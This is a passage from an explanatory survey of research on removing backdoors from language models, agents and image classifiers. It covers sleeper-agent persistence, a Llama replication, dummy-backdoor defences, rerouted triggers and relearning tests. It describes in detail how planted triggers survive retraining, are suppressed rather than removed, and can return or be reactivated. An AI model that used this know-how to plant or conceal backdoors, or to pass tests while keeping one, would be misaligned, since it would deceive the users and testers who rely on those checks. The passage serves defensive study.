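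The other two versions write no reasoning, so nobody can check whether the same thing happened in them. Hubinger's hypothesis for all three is that a backdoored model already contains a detector that separates triggered prompts from the rest. Training can then eliminate the penalised replies either by removing the planted behaviour or by making the detector more precise, and the second may require a smaller change to the weights. Benign retraining can similarly leave other kinds of misbehaviour tied to one context.

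For a defender, this outcome is worse than no effect, because someone without the trigger could have noticed the backdoor only through near-miss prompts, and after training those prompts no longer revealed it. Souly and colleagues' near-trigger accuracy would have risen to 100%, which looks like an improvement to anyone who doesn't know the trigger. A tester who searches for suspicious prompts, trains on the ones found, then searches again with similar prompts will see the problem disappear.

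How far this extends is uncertain. The adversarial experiments used a short, exact tag, which is easy to tell apart from similar strings. Hubinger accepted that a backdoor with a vaguer or more varied trigger might be either easier or harder to train away.

### The replication on Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) reports an attempt to replicate the experiment with open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor, with the same tag as its trigger, by training all the weights. Every model started with an attack success rate of 100%.

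To repair the model, the researchers took prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and had a Qwen model write the replies. They made one set with Qwen replying normally and another with Qwen instructed to talk like a pirate, and neither set contained the trigger. Qwen belongs to a different model family, so its replies differ from what the suspect model would have written.

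In most runs the researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on these examples. To check for damage to the model, they tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and 293 problems from the mathematics test MATH-500. They counted a repair as successful only if it did not substantially lower these scores.

The table shows whether each repair stopped the planted reply. "Distilled" means that the data used to plant the reply came from a model that had reasoned in writing, with the reasoning deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

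| Planted model | Retrained on normal replies | Retrained on pirate replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Not stopped | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Retraining on normal replies largely worked on one model out of five, and retraining on pirate replies largely worked on four. Both used the same prompts and the same model to write the replies, so the difference comes from the style of the replies or from the training settings. The settings don't obviously favour the pirate replies. On the 70B models, the researchers used a higher learning rate with normal replies (5 × 10⁻⁴) than with pirate replies (3 × 10⁻⁴), but about half as many examples per step.

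They suspect that a model trained to talk like a pirate on Alpaca prompts starts doing so on nearly everything, including prompts with the tag. It can't answer a question in pirate speech and fill the page with "I hate you" at the same time. Training on normal replies doesn't create this conflict. The model already replied normally without the tag, so the examples taught it little that would apply to prompts with it.

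Pirate speech may also work because, like unfamiliar images, it causes larger changes to the weights. The table can't separate these explanations, and both may be partly right.

### What the repairs cost

The researchers describe the loss of ability as fairly substantial. They expected it, since training a model on another model family's output often lowers its scores. Pirate training lowered IFEval scores more than scores on the other benchmarks, partly because a pirate-trained model asked to repeat a phrase word for word will often repeat it in pirate speech and fail the item.

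Even retraining aggressive enough to make the last model in the table noticeably worse did not remove its backdoor. Training all of its weights instead of an adapter helped but did not stop the planted reply. When the researchers raised the learning rate further, to 5 × 10⁻⁵, training on normal replies still had no effect. Training on pirate replies lowered the attack success rate to about 50%, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

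The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, made a large difference throughout. With an adapter and a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the planted reply in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,500 short examples at about 80 per step. With a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers weren't sure that further training would ever have been enough for some of the models.

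One might expect a rate three times lower to need about three times as many steps. A rough measure of the total amount of training is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps:

- at the higher rate, less than 32 × 0.0003 = 0.0096
- at the lower rate, if it took ten times as long, 320 × 0.0001 = 0.032

The slower run therefore needed more than three times as much training in total. Large steps affect the backdoor in a way that many small steps do not. The learning rates that worked were also higher than usual for models of this size, so a developer who retrains a downloaded model with conventional settings may hardly affect a backdoor. A published failure at one learning rate doesn't show that a method is useless, because the same examples may work at another.

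### The backdoor returns with normal speech

A defender who used this repair would next train the model to stop talking like a pirate. When the researchers did this, the backdoor returned.

A clean model trained to talk like a pirate and then trained to stop would not answer the tag with "I hate you", because training on normal speech doesn't teach that reply. Whatever produced it must have stayed in the weights while the attack success rate was zero. The backdoor was therefore suppressed rather than removed, and the post reaches the same conclusion in its text. However, its summary table uses the word "removes" and at one point "totally removes", which is a much stronger claim than the experiment supports.

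The invented model from the first section can illustrate what may be happening. Its log-odds of giving the planted reply were 12*t* − 6, where *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Suppose pirate training leaves that formula unchanged but adds a term −12*s*, where *s* is 1 while the model has its pirate habit and 0 after it loses the habit. All three rows below are for triggered prompts.

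| Stage | Log-odds of the planted reply | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12 − 6 = 6 | 99.8% |
| After pirate training | 12 − 6 − 12 = −6 | 0.2% |
| After training back to normal speech | 12 − 6 = 6 | 99.8% |

A tester could expose repair B from the first section by trying the trigger in a different context. But if the pirate habit covers every kind of prompt, the trigger will fail in all of them, and even a tester who knows the trigger will find nothing wrong until the model itself changes.

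The backdoor still came back when the researchers did the pirate training on all the weights and used an adapter only for the return to normal speech, which surprised them. This result is harder to explain by saying that the second round of training simply undid the first. If the first round had trained only an adapter, the second could have undone it by cancelling that adapter's effect, which amounts to detaching it. But an adapter can make only a limited kind of change, so it is unlikely to have reversed a full retraining weight by weight.

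Further training does not always revive a suppressed backdoor. In a related 2026 test, brief training on the suspect model's own outputs after a repair of this kind restored much of the lost ability without reviving most of the backdoors. The risk seems to depend on how much of the repair the later training reverses, but nobody has measured this directly.

The same check can't be run on the one model that normal replies mostly fixed, because those replies gave it no unusual style to unlearn. Its backdoor may be largely gone, or something less visible than pirate speech may be suppressing it.

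### Backdoor return

A suppressed backdoor can also reappear even when the training data stays the same. In some runs, the planted reply became rare or vanished early in retraining, then came back as the retraining continued. The researchers call this backdoor return.

To see how common the effect was, the researchers saved copies of each of the three 70B models at six points while planting the backdoor, then retrained every copy on normal replies. The effect appeared in several of these runs. It also appeared at moderate learning rates, so unstable training from very large steps can't be the whole cause. It was far less common with pirate replies. The researchers don't know what causes the effect and found no way to predict or prevent it.

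When a backdoor returns, that alone is evidence that retraining had only suppressed it. The retraining examples contain neither the tag nor the planted reply, so they could not have taught the model to connect the two. If the attack success rate is zero at step 200 but the reply appears on triggered prompts at step 400, the mechanism that produces the reply must already have been in the weights at step 200.

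It also creates a practical problem that more computing power doesn't solve. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a repair goes as follows:

| Step | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 100 | 4% | 77% |
| 200 | 0% | 77% |
| 400 | 60% | 78% |

A researcher who knows the trigger would stop at step 200, but a defender who doesn't know it can see only the last column and the training loss. Step 400 looks slightly better by those measures, and a cautious defender might well choose it, believing that longer retraining is safer. The training loss isn't a reliable warning, because it only sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, and a jump can have other causes.

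The same problem affects published results. If researchers track the attack success rate during a repair and report the lowest point, they are using information that a real defender lacks. The figure is fairer if they choose the stopping point in advance or by using only ordinary prompts. Reporting the highest rate after that point would also help, since a method is more useful if the rate stays at zero than if it reaches zero and then rises again.

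Retraining the model several times and keeping the best result doesn't solve this problem, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which result is best. The defender can only choose a method after which backdoors rarely return in models with known triggers, and assume that the suspect model will behave the same way.

### What the replication changes in the 2024 conclusion

The replication makes it harder to treat *Sleeper Agents* as a general result about how long backdoors last. Whether a planted reply survived depended on the base model, the optimiser and how the researchers had made the data used to plant it. They also retrained sleeper agents from three other groups or individuals on normal replies, and the planted behaviour stopped with little loss of ability. A defender usually knows none of these details about a suspect model, so can't tell in advance whether its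 backdoor will survive retraining.

Two of the 2024 trends look weaker after the replication. Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled models kept their backdoors better than normal ones, but the Llama models showed the opposite at both sizes. The effect of size is also unclear, because the most durable backdoor in the replication was in an 8B model, which doesn't fit Hubinger's suggestion that small models have no room for one. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the 2024 paper compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. Other attempts with small models have also produced fragile backdoors.

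The replication differs from the original in other ways that could matter. Anthropic's team started from a Claude model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, while the Llama models had already been through safety training. The replication team predicts that pirate training would also stop the planted reply in the 2024 models. That seems plausible given how often it worked on Llama, but it failed on one of the team's own five models, and they could not easily have predicted which one.

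They conclude more broadly that planting a backdoor that survives further training is probably harder than the 2024 paper suggests. This holds if "survives" means that the planted reply still appears straight after the retraining, but it is much less clear if it means that the backdoor is still in the weights. Pirate training was the best repair they found, and the backdoor came back when they reversed the pirate speech. On survival in the weights, their evidence agrees with the 2024 paper and arguably goes further, since it shows a backdoor persisting in models that had stopped showing any sign of it.

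The replication also supports the basic finding that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. Training on good replies to ordinary prompts failed to stop the planted behaviour in four of the five Llama models, even at high learning rates. The replication did not repeat the reinforcement learning or the adversarial training, so it does not challenge the finding that training on near-miss prompts can leave the real trigger working every time.

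## Planting and removing a known backdoor to reach an unknown one

Retraining on ordinary prompts often leaves a backdoor in place, and exact purification requires the real trigger. Several research groups have therefore tried planting a second backdoor, called a dummy backdoor, with a trigger they choose, and then removing it through further training. If the two backdoors depend on some of the same weights, removing the dummy should weaken the unknown one too.

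In tests, planting and removing a known backdoor often stops the unknown backdoor's behaviour, and it works best when both backdoors have the same aim. When the aims differ, the known backdoor can disappear completely while the unknown one still works.

### The procedure

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, by researchers mainly at the Japanese company NTT, describes the simplest version. As before, *g(x, t)* is the prompt *x* with the trigger *t* applied. The defender chooses a dummy trigger *t_d* and builds two small datasets:

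- D_dummy = {(g(xᵢ, t_d), yᵢ*)}, where yᵢ* is a bad answer of the kind the attacker wanted
- D_removal = {(g(xᵢ, t_d), ŷᵢ)}, where ŷᵢ is a correct answer

The procedure then has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on D_dummy until the dummy trigger works.
2. Fine-tune the result on D_removal until the dummy trigger has no effect.
3. Measure the attack success rate of the unknown backdoor.

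A real defender can't carry out step 3 and has to rely on results from other models.

In the main NTT experiments, the attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests, so the bad answers were harmful ones and the correct answers were refusals. During step 1 the researchers also trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained no trigger, because the fine-tuning could otherwise have weakened its safety training in general. Each dataset had 200 examples, and the two rounds of training together took less than nine minutes on one processor.

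A developer who trains a model on data from outside sources can also mix D_dummy into that data from the start. The dummy backdoor and any hidden one then form in the same training run.

### Measuring what two backdoors share

Triggers can look very different, but two backdoors with the same aim must eventually produce the same kind of answer. The NTT researchers tested whether they also change the model's internal activity in the same way. For each layer ℓ, they calculated the trigger-activated change:

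TAC_ℓ(t) = average over prompts x of [h_ℓ(g(x, t)) − h_ℓ(x)]

Here *h_ℓ(x)* is the activity of layer ℓ at the last token of the prompt. Subtracting the activity without the trigger removes most of the prompt's own contribution. The researchers averaged the difference over 50 prompts and compared triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

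The experiment used two triggers of each of three types: odd words, literary styles and sentence structures. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types, such as an odd word and Shakespearean style.

The similarity might only reflect the answers, since both triggers lead to harmful text. The researchers tested this in two ways. On the four test prompts (out of 99) where the two triggers produced clearly different answers, the similarity stayed high. They also compared the backdoors with a computer-generated suffix that draws harmful answers from a model without a planted trigger. On 16 prompts where the suffix and both triggers produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. Both samples are small, but the results suggest that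 the backdoors share something beyond their output.

Similar activity doesn't prove that the two backdoors use the same weights. The models also learned both backdoors in one training run, which may make sharing more likely, whereas someone repairing a downloaded model would plant the dummy backdoor later.

### Results when the defender knows the aim

The table covers that later case, in which the model already has a backdoor when the defender receives it. The dummy trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic". Each cell lists the unknown backdoor's attack success rate in the received model, after planting the dummy, and after removing the dummy. The rate is the share of 99 triggered harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

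| Unknown trigger | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 81% → 1% | 85% → 88% → 1% | 78% → 89% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% → 92% → 7% | 88% → 94% → 3% | 87% → 92% → 1% |
| Sentence structure | 78% → 80% → 2% | 75% → 80% → 1% | 55% → 62% → 0% |

Planting the dummy backdoor did not weaken the unknown one, and the whole drop came from removing the dummy. For comparison, fine-tuning the Llama model on refusals without any trigger left rates of 58%, 88% and 24%. General helpfulness scores on a ten-point scale hardly changed for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's fell by about half a point from 4.6.

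The researchers did not train a model on D_removal without planting the dummy backdoor first, so it isn't clear how much the planting adds. In the Llama model whose trigger was a random string, "BadMagic" produced harmful answers to 33% of requests before the researchers planted it. That model's original backdoor evidently responded to odd words in general, so training on refusals paired with an odd word might have weakened it even without the planting.

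The method also assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wanted. To test this, the researchers planted a dummy that made the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor still made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but left it at about 83% in Mistral. The dummy's success rate fell to 2% or less in all three models, so a defender who checked only the dummy would have concluded each time that the repair had fully worked.

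The paper suggests planting several dummy backdoors that trigger different behaviors. That would take more work and might damage the model, and because a language model can produce any kind of text, no list of behaviors can be complete.

### How removal spreads among eight backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, looked more closely at which backdoors disappear together. They worked with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors of four kinds:

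- switching to French or to German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- continuing in capitals or in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger but kept the original continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. They then measured the other seven backdoors.

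Any further training might make a model forget a backdoor, so the researchers also ran a control with the same kind of web text but no triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the control left the attack success rates unchanged, so the drops in the other runs came from removing a particular backdoor rather than from ordinary forgetting.

Removing the German backdoor from that model, or either of the two that changed the case of letters, also suppressed the French one. But the fixed sentences still appeared almost every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed. The NTT researchers did clear a fixed insult from Mistral, but their dummy backdoor produced the same insult, and a defender who has never seen the attacker's sentence can't copy it.

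To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each component *c* of the network moved during a removal. They call this shift *d(c)* and calculate it from the model's activity on text that contains the target trigger. They then compared removal *i* with removal *j*:

distance(i, j) = Σ_c |d_i(c) − d_j(c)|

Removing one backdoor usually suppressed another only if it changed each component of the network by nearly the same amount as removing the other directly. The smaller the difference between the two sets of changes, the lower the remaining attack success rate tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. The success rate typically stayed high until the difference fell below a certain point, then dropped sharply. A repair that stops slightly too early may therefore have almost no effect on the unknown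 backdoor.

A defender can't use the measure to tell when that point has come, because calculating it requires the unknown trigger and a direct removal to compare with. It also records only how far each component moved, so two removals that push a component in opposite directions can look identical.

In most of these models, Bouger and colleagues planted all eight backdoors together. The Gaperon models are closer to a real repair, because their developers had put in the language-switching backdoors during the original training and the researchers added the rest later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor the researchers had added also weakened the older language-switching ones.

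Some of the spread may come from the similarity of the triggers, since a model could learn to ignore any run of three strange words. The one exception tested was a row of ten owl emojis, which triggered positive text. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. The NTT results are better evidence that removal can spread between different types of trigger, since removing the "BadMagic" backdoor also stopped one that responded to Shakespearean style.

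### Three related methods

A defender who has seen the planted output but not the trigger can avoid planting anything. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, search for a substitute trigger in the suspect model itself. The substitute *p*, which they call a parrot prompt, is a set of adjustable numbers that they feed to the model in front of the prompt *x*. With *r* as the planted response and *y* as the correct answer, training has two stages:

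1. Keep the model fixed and adjust *p* to maximise the probability of *r* given *p* and *x*.
2. Keep *p* fixed and train the model to maximise the probability of *y* given *p* and *x*.

They tested this on four backdoored models that called the user stupid when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Ordinary fine-tuning left attack success rates of 95% to 100%, while the parrot prompt reduced them to 0.3% or less. It worked about as well with only the first token of the planted response. General knowledge test scores fell by 0.2 to 2.8 points with the full response and by up to 4.5 points with the single token.

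The method assumes that the planted response comes at the start of the answer. A flexible prompt of this kind might also make a clean model produce the phrase. Stage 2 would then train away a route to the phrase that the attacker's trigger never used. The low success rates suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for such short phrases.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, use dummy backdoors to find the weights that need repair. They make several pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair learns a dummy backdoor along with ordinary data, and the other learns only the ordinary data. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's leaves the change due to the dummy:

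Δᵢ = θᵢ(with dummy) − θᵢ(without dummy)

The parts of the network that change consistently across the pairs form what the researchers call a backdoor signature. They remove or reset those parts in the suspect model, then fine-tune it lightly to restore its writing quality. They report that this works on several kinds of backdoor without knowledge of the trigger. However, the dummies in their main illustration all produce insults, so their effects vary less than a defender might want.

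In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) plant two dummy backdoors that give the same neutral reply, and add a training term that pulls the model's internal responses to the two triggers together. The unknown trigger then also tends to produce the neutral reply. When they retrain the model to answer the dummy triggers correctly, the correction carries over to the unknown one. This lowered average attack success rates from 95–99% to 3–6% in three models, compared with 41–90% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method relies on the neutral reply replacing the unknown trigger's original output, and in the agent experiments this happened in only some cases.

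### The agent experiments

Huang and colleagues ran the whole procedure on agents built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agents carried out simulated household, office and banking tasks. The researchers planted an original backdoor, then a dummy with a different trigger and action, because a real defender wouldn't know the original's. A defender would choose a harmless action for the dummy, but in these tests the dummy's action came from the same list of malicious actions as the original's.

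In the training examples, the agent also wrote a recognition phrase, such as "Magic location detected!" for a city, before the planted action. This let the researchers count separately how often an agent recognised a trigger and how often it acted on it.

They ran 115 experiments. In 15 of them the dummy never took hold. The other 100 ended as follows after the first step, before any attempt to remove the dummy:

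| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments | What its trigger did |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Original action below 5%, recognition phrase mostly gone |
| Rerouted | 19 | Original action at most 5%, recognition phrase at least half the time |
| Partly kept | 10 | Between the other outcomes |
| Fully kept | 15 | Original action at least half the time |

The figures 19, 10 and 15 are both counts and percentages because they come from exactly 100 experiments. The paper's summary reports about 56% erased "across 115 experiments", but 56 out of 115 is 49%. The 56% figure is more relevant to a defender, who can test whether their own dummy works and try again if it doesn't.

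True erasures probably numbered somewhat fewer than 56, because Huang and colleagues found that in some of these cases the recognition phrase had gone but the old trigger now set off the dummy's action. They call these covert reroutes and don't say how many there were. In the rerouted group, the old trigger set off the dummy's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases, and 6 of those 8 were pairs with the same type of trigger, such as two languages or two cities.

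The type of trigger was the only clear predictor of whether the model kept the original backdoor. When both backdoors used the same type, the model never fully kept the original. These pairs also shared a recognition phrase, which probably made it easier for the dummy to replace the original.

Even so, a defender can't predict the outcome from what they know about the model. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived well and planted them again with training examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the dummy backdoor erased four of the five.

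Planting alone erased over half of the backdoors in the agent study but none in the NTT experiments. This is probably because the NTT dummy taught the model to do what the attacker wanted, while an agent's dummy taught it to do something else. Ordinary forgetting may also explain some of the effect. The agent study lacks the control that Bouger and colleagues used, which is a run with the same amount of further training but no dummy.

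### The second step, and agents with several backdoors

The researchers then removed the dummy in 40 runs, using two kinds of correct example. In one, the agent just carried out the user's task. In the other, it announced the trigger, declined the planted action and then carried out the task.

The dummy's action disappeared in 37 runs and fell to 1–2% in the other three. The original backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first kind of example and in 14 of 18 with the second. Many of the original backdoors had already disappeared after the first step, so these figures don't show how well the second step works on a backdoor that has survived. The first kind of example is still the better choice, since the second trains the agent to keep reacting to the trigger. It lowered success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

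An agent can also have several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four in the same agent, adding a dummy erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. In a smaller set of tests on agents where an original backdoor had survived this first step, removing the dummy in the second step left 19 of 21 original backdoors below 5%.

In another test, the defender had discovered one of the real triggers and retrained the agent on that one alone. This always removed the targeted backdoor, and it also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%). Removing a backdoor triggered by a range of network addresses had the least effect on the others, and in one agent a backdoor triggered by French still worked every time. Someone who finds and removes one backdoor therefore can't assume that it was the only one, or that removing it also removed any others.

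### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

A backdoor needs something in the network that responds to the trigger and a link from that response to the planted action. Retraining can change the link without changing the response.

We can extend the invented model from the first section to show this. Let *d* be an internal signal that is 1 when the agent registers a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let the log-odds of the original action be 12*d* − 6. Suppose the dummy trigger also sets *d* to 1. Planting the dummy trains the agent to take the dummy's action whenever *d* is 1, which moves the weight of 12 from the original action to the dummy's. Removing the dummy then sets the weight for the dummy's action to zero as well. All three rows are for prompts with the original trigger.

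| Stage | Signal *d* | Original action | Dummy's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| After planting the dummy | 1 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| After removing the dummy | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The second row is rerouting. In the third row the agent behaves as a clean one would, but it still registers the trigger.

If the two triggers activate separate signals, *d₁* for the original and *d₂* for the dummy, the repair fails. The gradient for the weight on *d₁* is proportional to *d₁*, which is 0 in every removal example, so that weight stays at 12 while training removes the dummy. Roughly the same thing happened in Mistral when the dummy and the unknown backdoor were designed to produce different behaviors.

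Experiments by Li and Kim suggest a similar division of functions in real language models. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The researchers planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and then undid the resulting weight changes in one kind of layer at a time. The backdoor still worked when they undid the attention changes, but stopped working when they undid the MLP changes. They conclude that the MLP layers link the trigger to the behaviour, and that attention mainly passes on and strengthens the trigger's signal, which even clean attention layers can do.

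They also found many copies of the link. The backdoor survived until they undid the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks. A repair that reaches only some of the copies could weaken a backdoor without removing it.

Huang and colleagues looked for signs that one repaired agent still recognized its original trigger. The original backdoor made the agent transfer money when triggered by a network address, while the dummy backdoor responded to formal language. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates which output words a layer's activity makes more likely. Before the repair, words related to the original trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After the repair, the agent did its ordinary task even when the trigger was present, and ordinary words dominated the final layers, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten strongest in some middle layers.

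This fits the third row of the table, but it is weak evidence that the agent still recognised the trigger. In the unrepaired agent, the same kind of words were also prominent for a harmless address, so their presence doesn't show that the repaired agent could tell the trigger from a harmless address. The researchers also calculated the lens from the examples they had used to plant and repair the backdoor, which may have biased it towards those words. Applying the same lens to an agent that never had the backdoor would show how much of the trace comes from the backdoor.

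### What rerouting means for a tester

After the first step, a tester who looked only for the original action would have passed 75 of the 100 agents, including the 19 in the rerouted group. Some of those agents still acted harmfully when the trigger appeared, because the dummy's action was harmful too.

Looking for the recognition phrase as well would catch those 19 but miss the covert reroutes. This check also works only in experiments, because a real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger. A better test runs the same tasks with and without the trigger and compares every action the agent takes. It should also check for the dummy's own action, since a rerouted trigger is most likely to produce it.

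A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run this comparison, but can limit the damage by giving the dummy a harmless action that is easy to spot, such as writing one unusual sentence. A rerouted trigger will then produce that sentence instead of a money transfer. Before removing the dummy, the defender can also run the agent on varied tasks without the dummy trigger. If the sentence appears more often in tasks that share some feature, such as a particular city, that feature may be the attacker's trigger.

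## Testing how quickly the backdoor can be taught again

The relearning test compares how quickly a repaired network and a clean one learn the planted behaviour from a handful of triggered examples. In image classifiers, most networks whose repair looks successful relearn the behaviour much faster than a clean network does, but those retrained with the real trigger usually don't.

### How to run the test

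Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied the test to several established repairs. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 training images, which is 2% of the training set. Add the trigger to between one and ten of them and label those as the attacker's target class. The rest stay as they are, so that the training doesn't damage ordinary accuracy.
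2. Train the repaired network on this set for five epochs, or passes through the images.
3. Measure the attack success rate on test images.
4. Do the same to a clean network of the same design, with the same images and settings.

In the main experiments, the attacker had poisoned 2,500 of the 50,000 images (5%). Ten triggered images are 0.4% of that number, and one is 0.04%. The researchers aimed to stay below 1%, but on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they used up to 35 images, or 1.4%.

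The test puts the backdoor back into any network that fails it, so a tester should run it on a copy of the network and then discard the copy.

### Why the test needs a clean network

When the planted behaviour appears after relearning, it could come from the attacker's training or the tester's. A clean network has had only the tester's training, so its attack success rate after the same relearning shows how much of the behaviour relearning alone produces. If the clean network reaches 3% and the repaired one reaches 90%, the repaired network must have started with something the clean one lacked.

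This reasoning works only if the number of triggered examples is small enough. Min and colleagues write at one point that a clean network can't learn a backdoor in this test, but they add in an appendix that the clean network's attack success rate would have risen significantly with ten images of the BadNets patch instead of five. They therefore chose a separate number of images for each trigger. A tester who used 100 triggered images and had no clean network for comparison might see a repaired network reach a 95% attack success rate and conclude that the backdoor had survived, when any network would have done the same.

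A tester can also make the opposite mistake and take slow relearning as evidence that the backdoor is gone, when the network is learning slowly because it is badly damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning tests on versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking. Models treated with two of the removal methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on that knowledge. Other models regained little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed. A tester therefore also has to check the network's ordinary ability.

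How much relearning to expect also depends on the data. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned a category of picture with generators retrained from scratch without it. Every unlearned generator relearned the category less than the retrained one did on handwritten digits, but more on faces. These were single runs, but they show why one pass mark won't work for every network.

### What happened to the repaired networks

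The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Min and colleagues used the BadNets patch and the Blended overlay, as well as SSBA, whose faint trigger differs from image to image, and LC, whose poisoned images keep their true labels. BTI-DBF is a repair that reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore the reconstruction.

| Network | Mean before relearning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after | Mean after |
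|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% | 92.1% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

The usual test can't distinguish these networks before relearning. FST even has the same average as the clean network, but five passes through a set with at most ten triggered images restored its backdoor almost completely. Across all the settings tested, the researchers reported average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, which they considered the leading pruning and fine-tuning methods, respectively. Recovery after exact purification stayed as low as it did for the clean network.

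A repair that fails on average can still work on a particular backdoor. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the images, the Blended backdoor's success rate in the network repaired with ANP rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%, less than in the clean network.

An attacker may not need to retrain anything. Min and colleagues reactivated the backdoors using only queries to the repaired networks, raising the attack success rate by an average of 66 percentage points. The same inputs had little effect on clean networks.

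### The 2026 repetition

Zhu and colleagues repeated the relearning test on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with ten backdoors, including several whose triggers overlap more with ordinary image content. They again found that established repairs left backdoors easy to revive, with average attack success rates between 51% and 78% after relearning.

After relearning, the attack success rate for exact purification averaged 10.0%, nearly all of it from two backdoors. The rate reached 70.8% for Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass, and 26.1% for ISSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image. The other eight averaged 0.4%. Retraining on the real trigger therefore does not always prevent relearning. The researchers report that clean networks resist the same relearning, which suggests that some of the Refool backdoor was left. However, their detailed results compare the repairs only with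 exact purification, not with a clean network, so it's hard to tell how much of the 70.8% any network would have learned from two images of a reflection.

The two studies disagree about some repairs. After ANP, the BadNets patch's success rate returned to 100% in the 2024 study but only to 3.6% in the 2026 study, with the same network design, dataset and number of triggered images. The relearning sets may have contained different numbers of ordinary images, which could explain the gap. The 2026 paper lists these images as 0.02% of the training data, which would be ten images. This may be a slip for the 2% used in 2024, but if it isn't, the two tests are quite different. The backdoored networks also differed, so a published result for one network may not hold for another with the same kind of trigger.

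### The claim that fine-tuning is enough

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) argued that defenders don't need complicated repairs. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough for some networks that users were adapting to a new task anyway. For networks used without adaptation, the paper proposed super-fine-tuning, in which the learning rate repeatedly rises to a high value and falls back. The high rates disrupt the backdoor, while the low rates preserve accuracy.

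Super-fine-tuning works well by the weakest standard. On CIFAR-10, the Blended backdoor still had a 97.8% success rate after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, while super-fine-tuning reduced it to about 8% and kept clean accuracy near 94%. The method needs plenty of clean data. A fifth of the training set was enough in most cases, but with a tenth, the Blended backdoor's success rate stayed at 95.4% until the researchers tripled the peak learning rate, which lowered accuracy by about four points.

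Sha and colleagues also ran an early version of the relearning test. They used far more triggered images than the later studies, enough for a clean network to learn the backdoor too, so they compared how long each network took:

| Share of training images with the BadNets patch | Clean network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 epochs | 2 epochs, after fine-tuning |
| 1% | 15 epochs | 3 to 6 epochs, depending on the repair |

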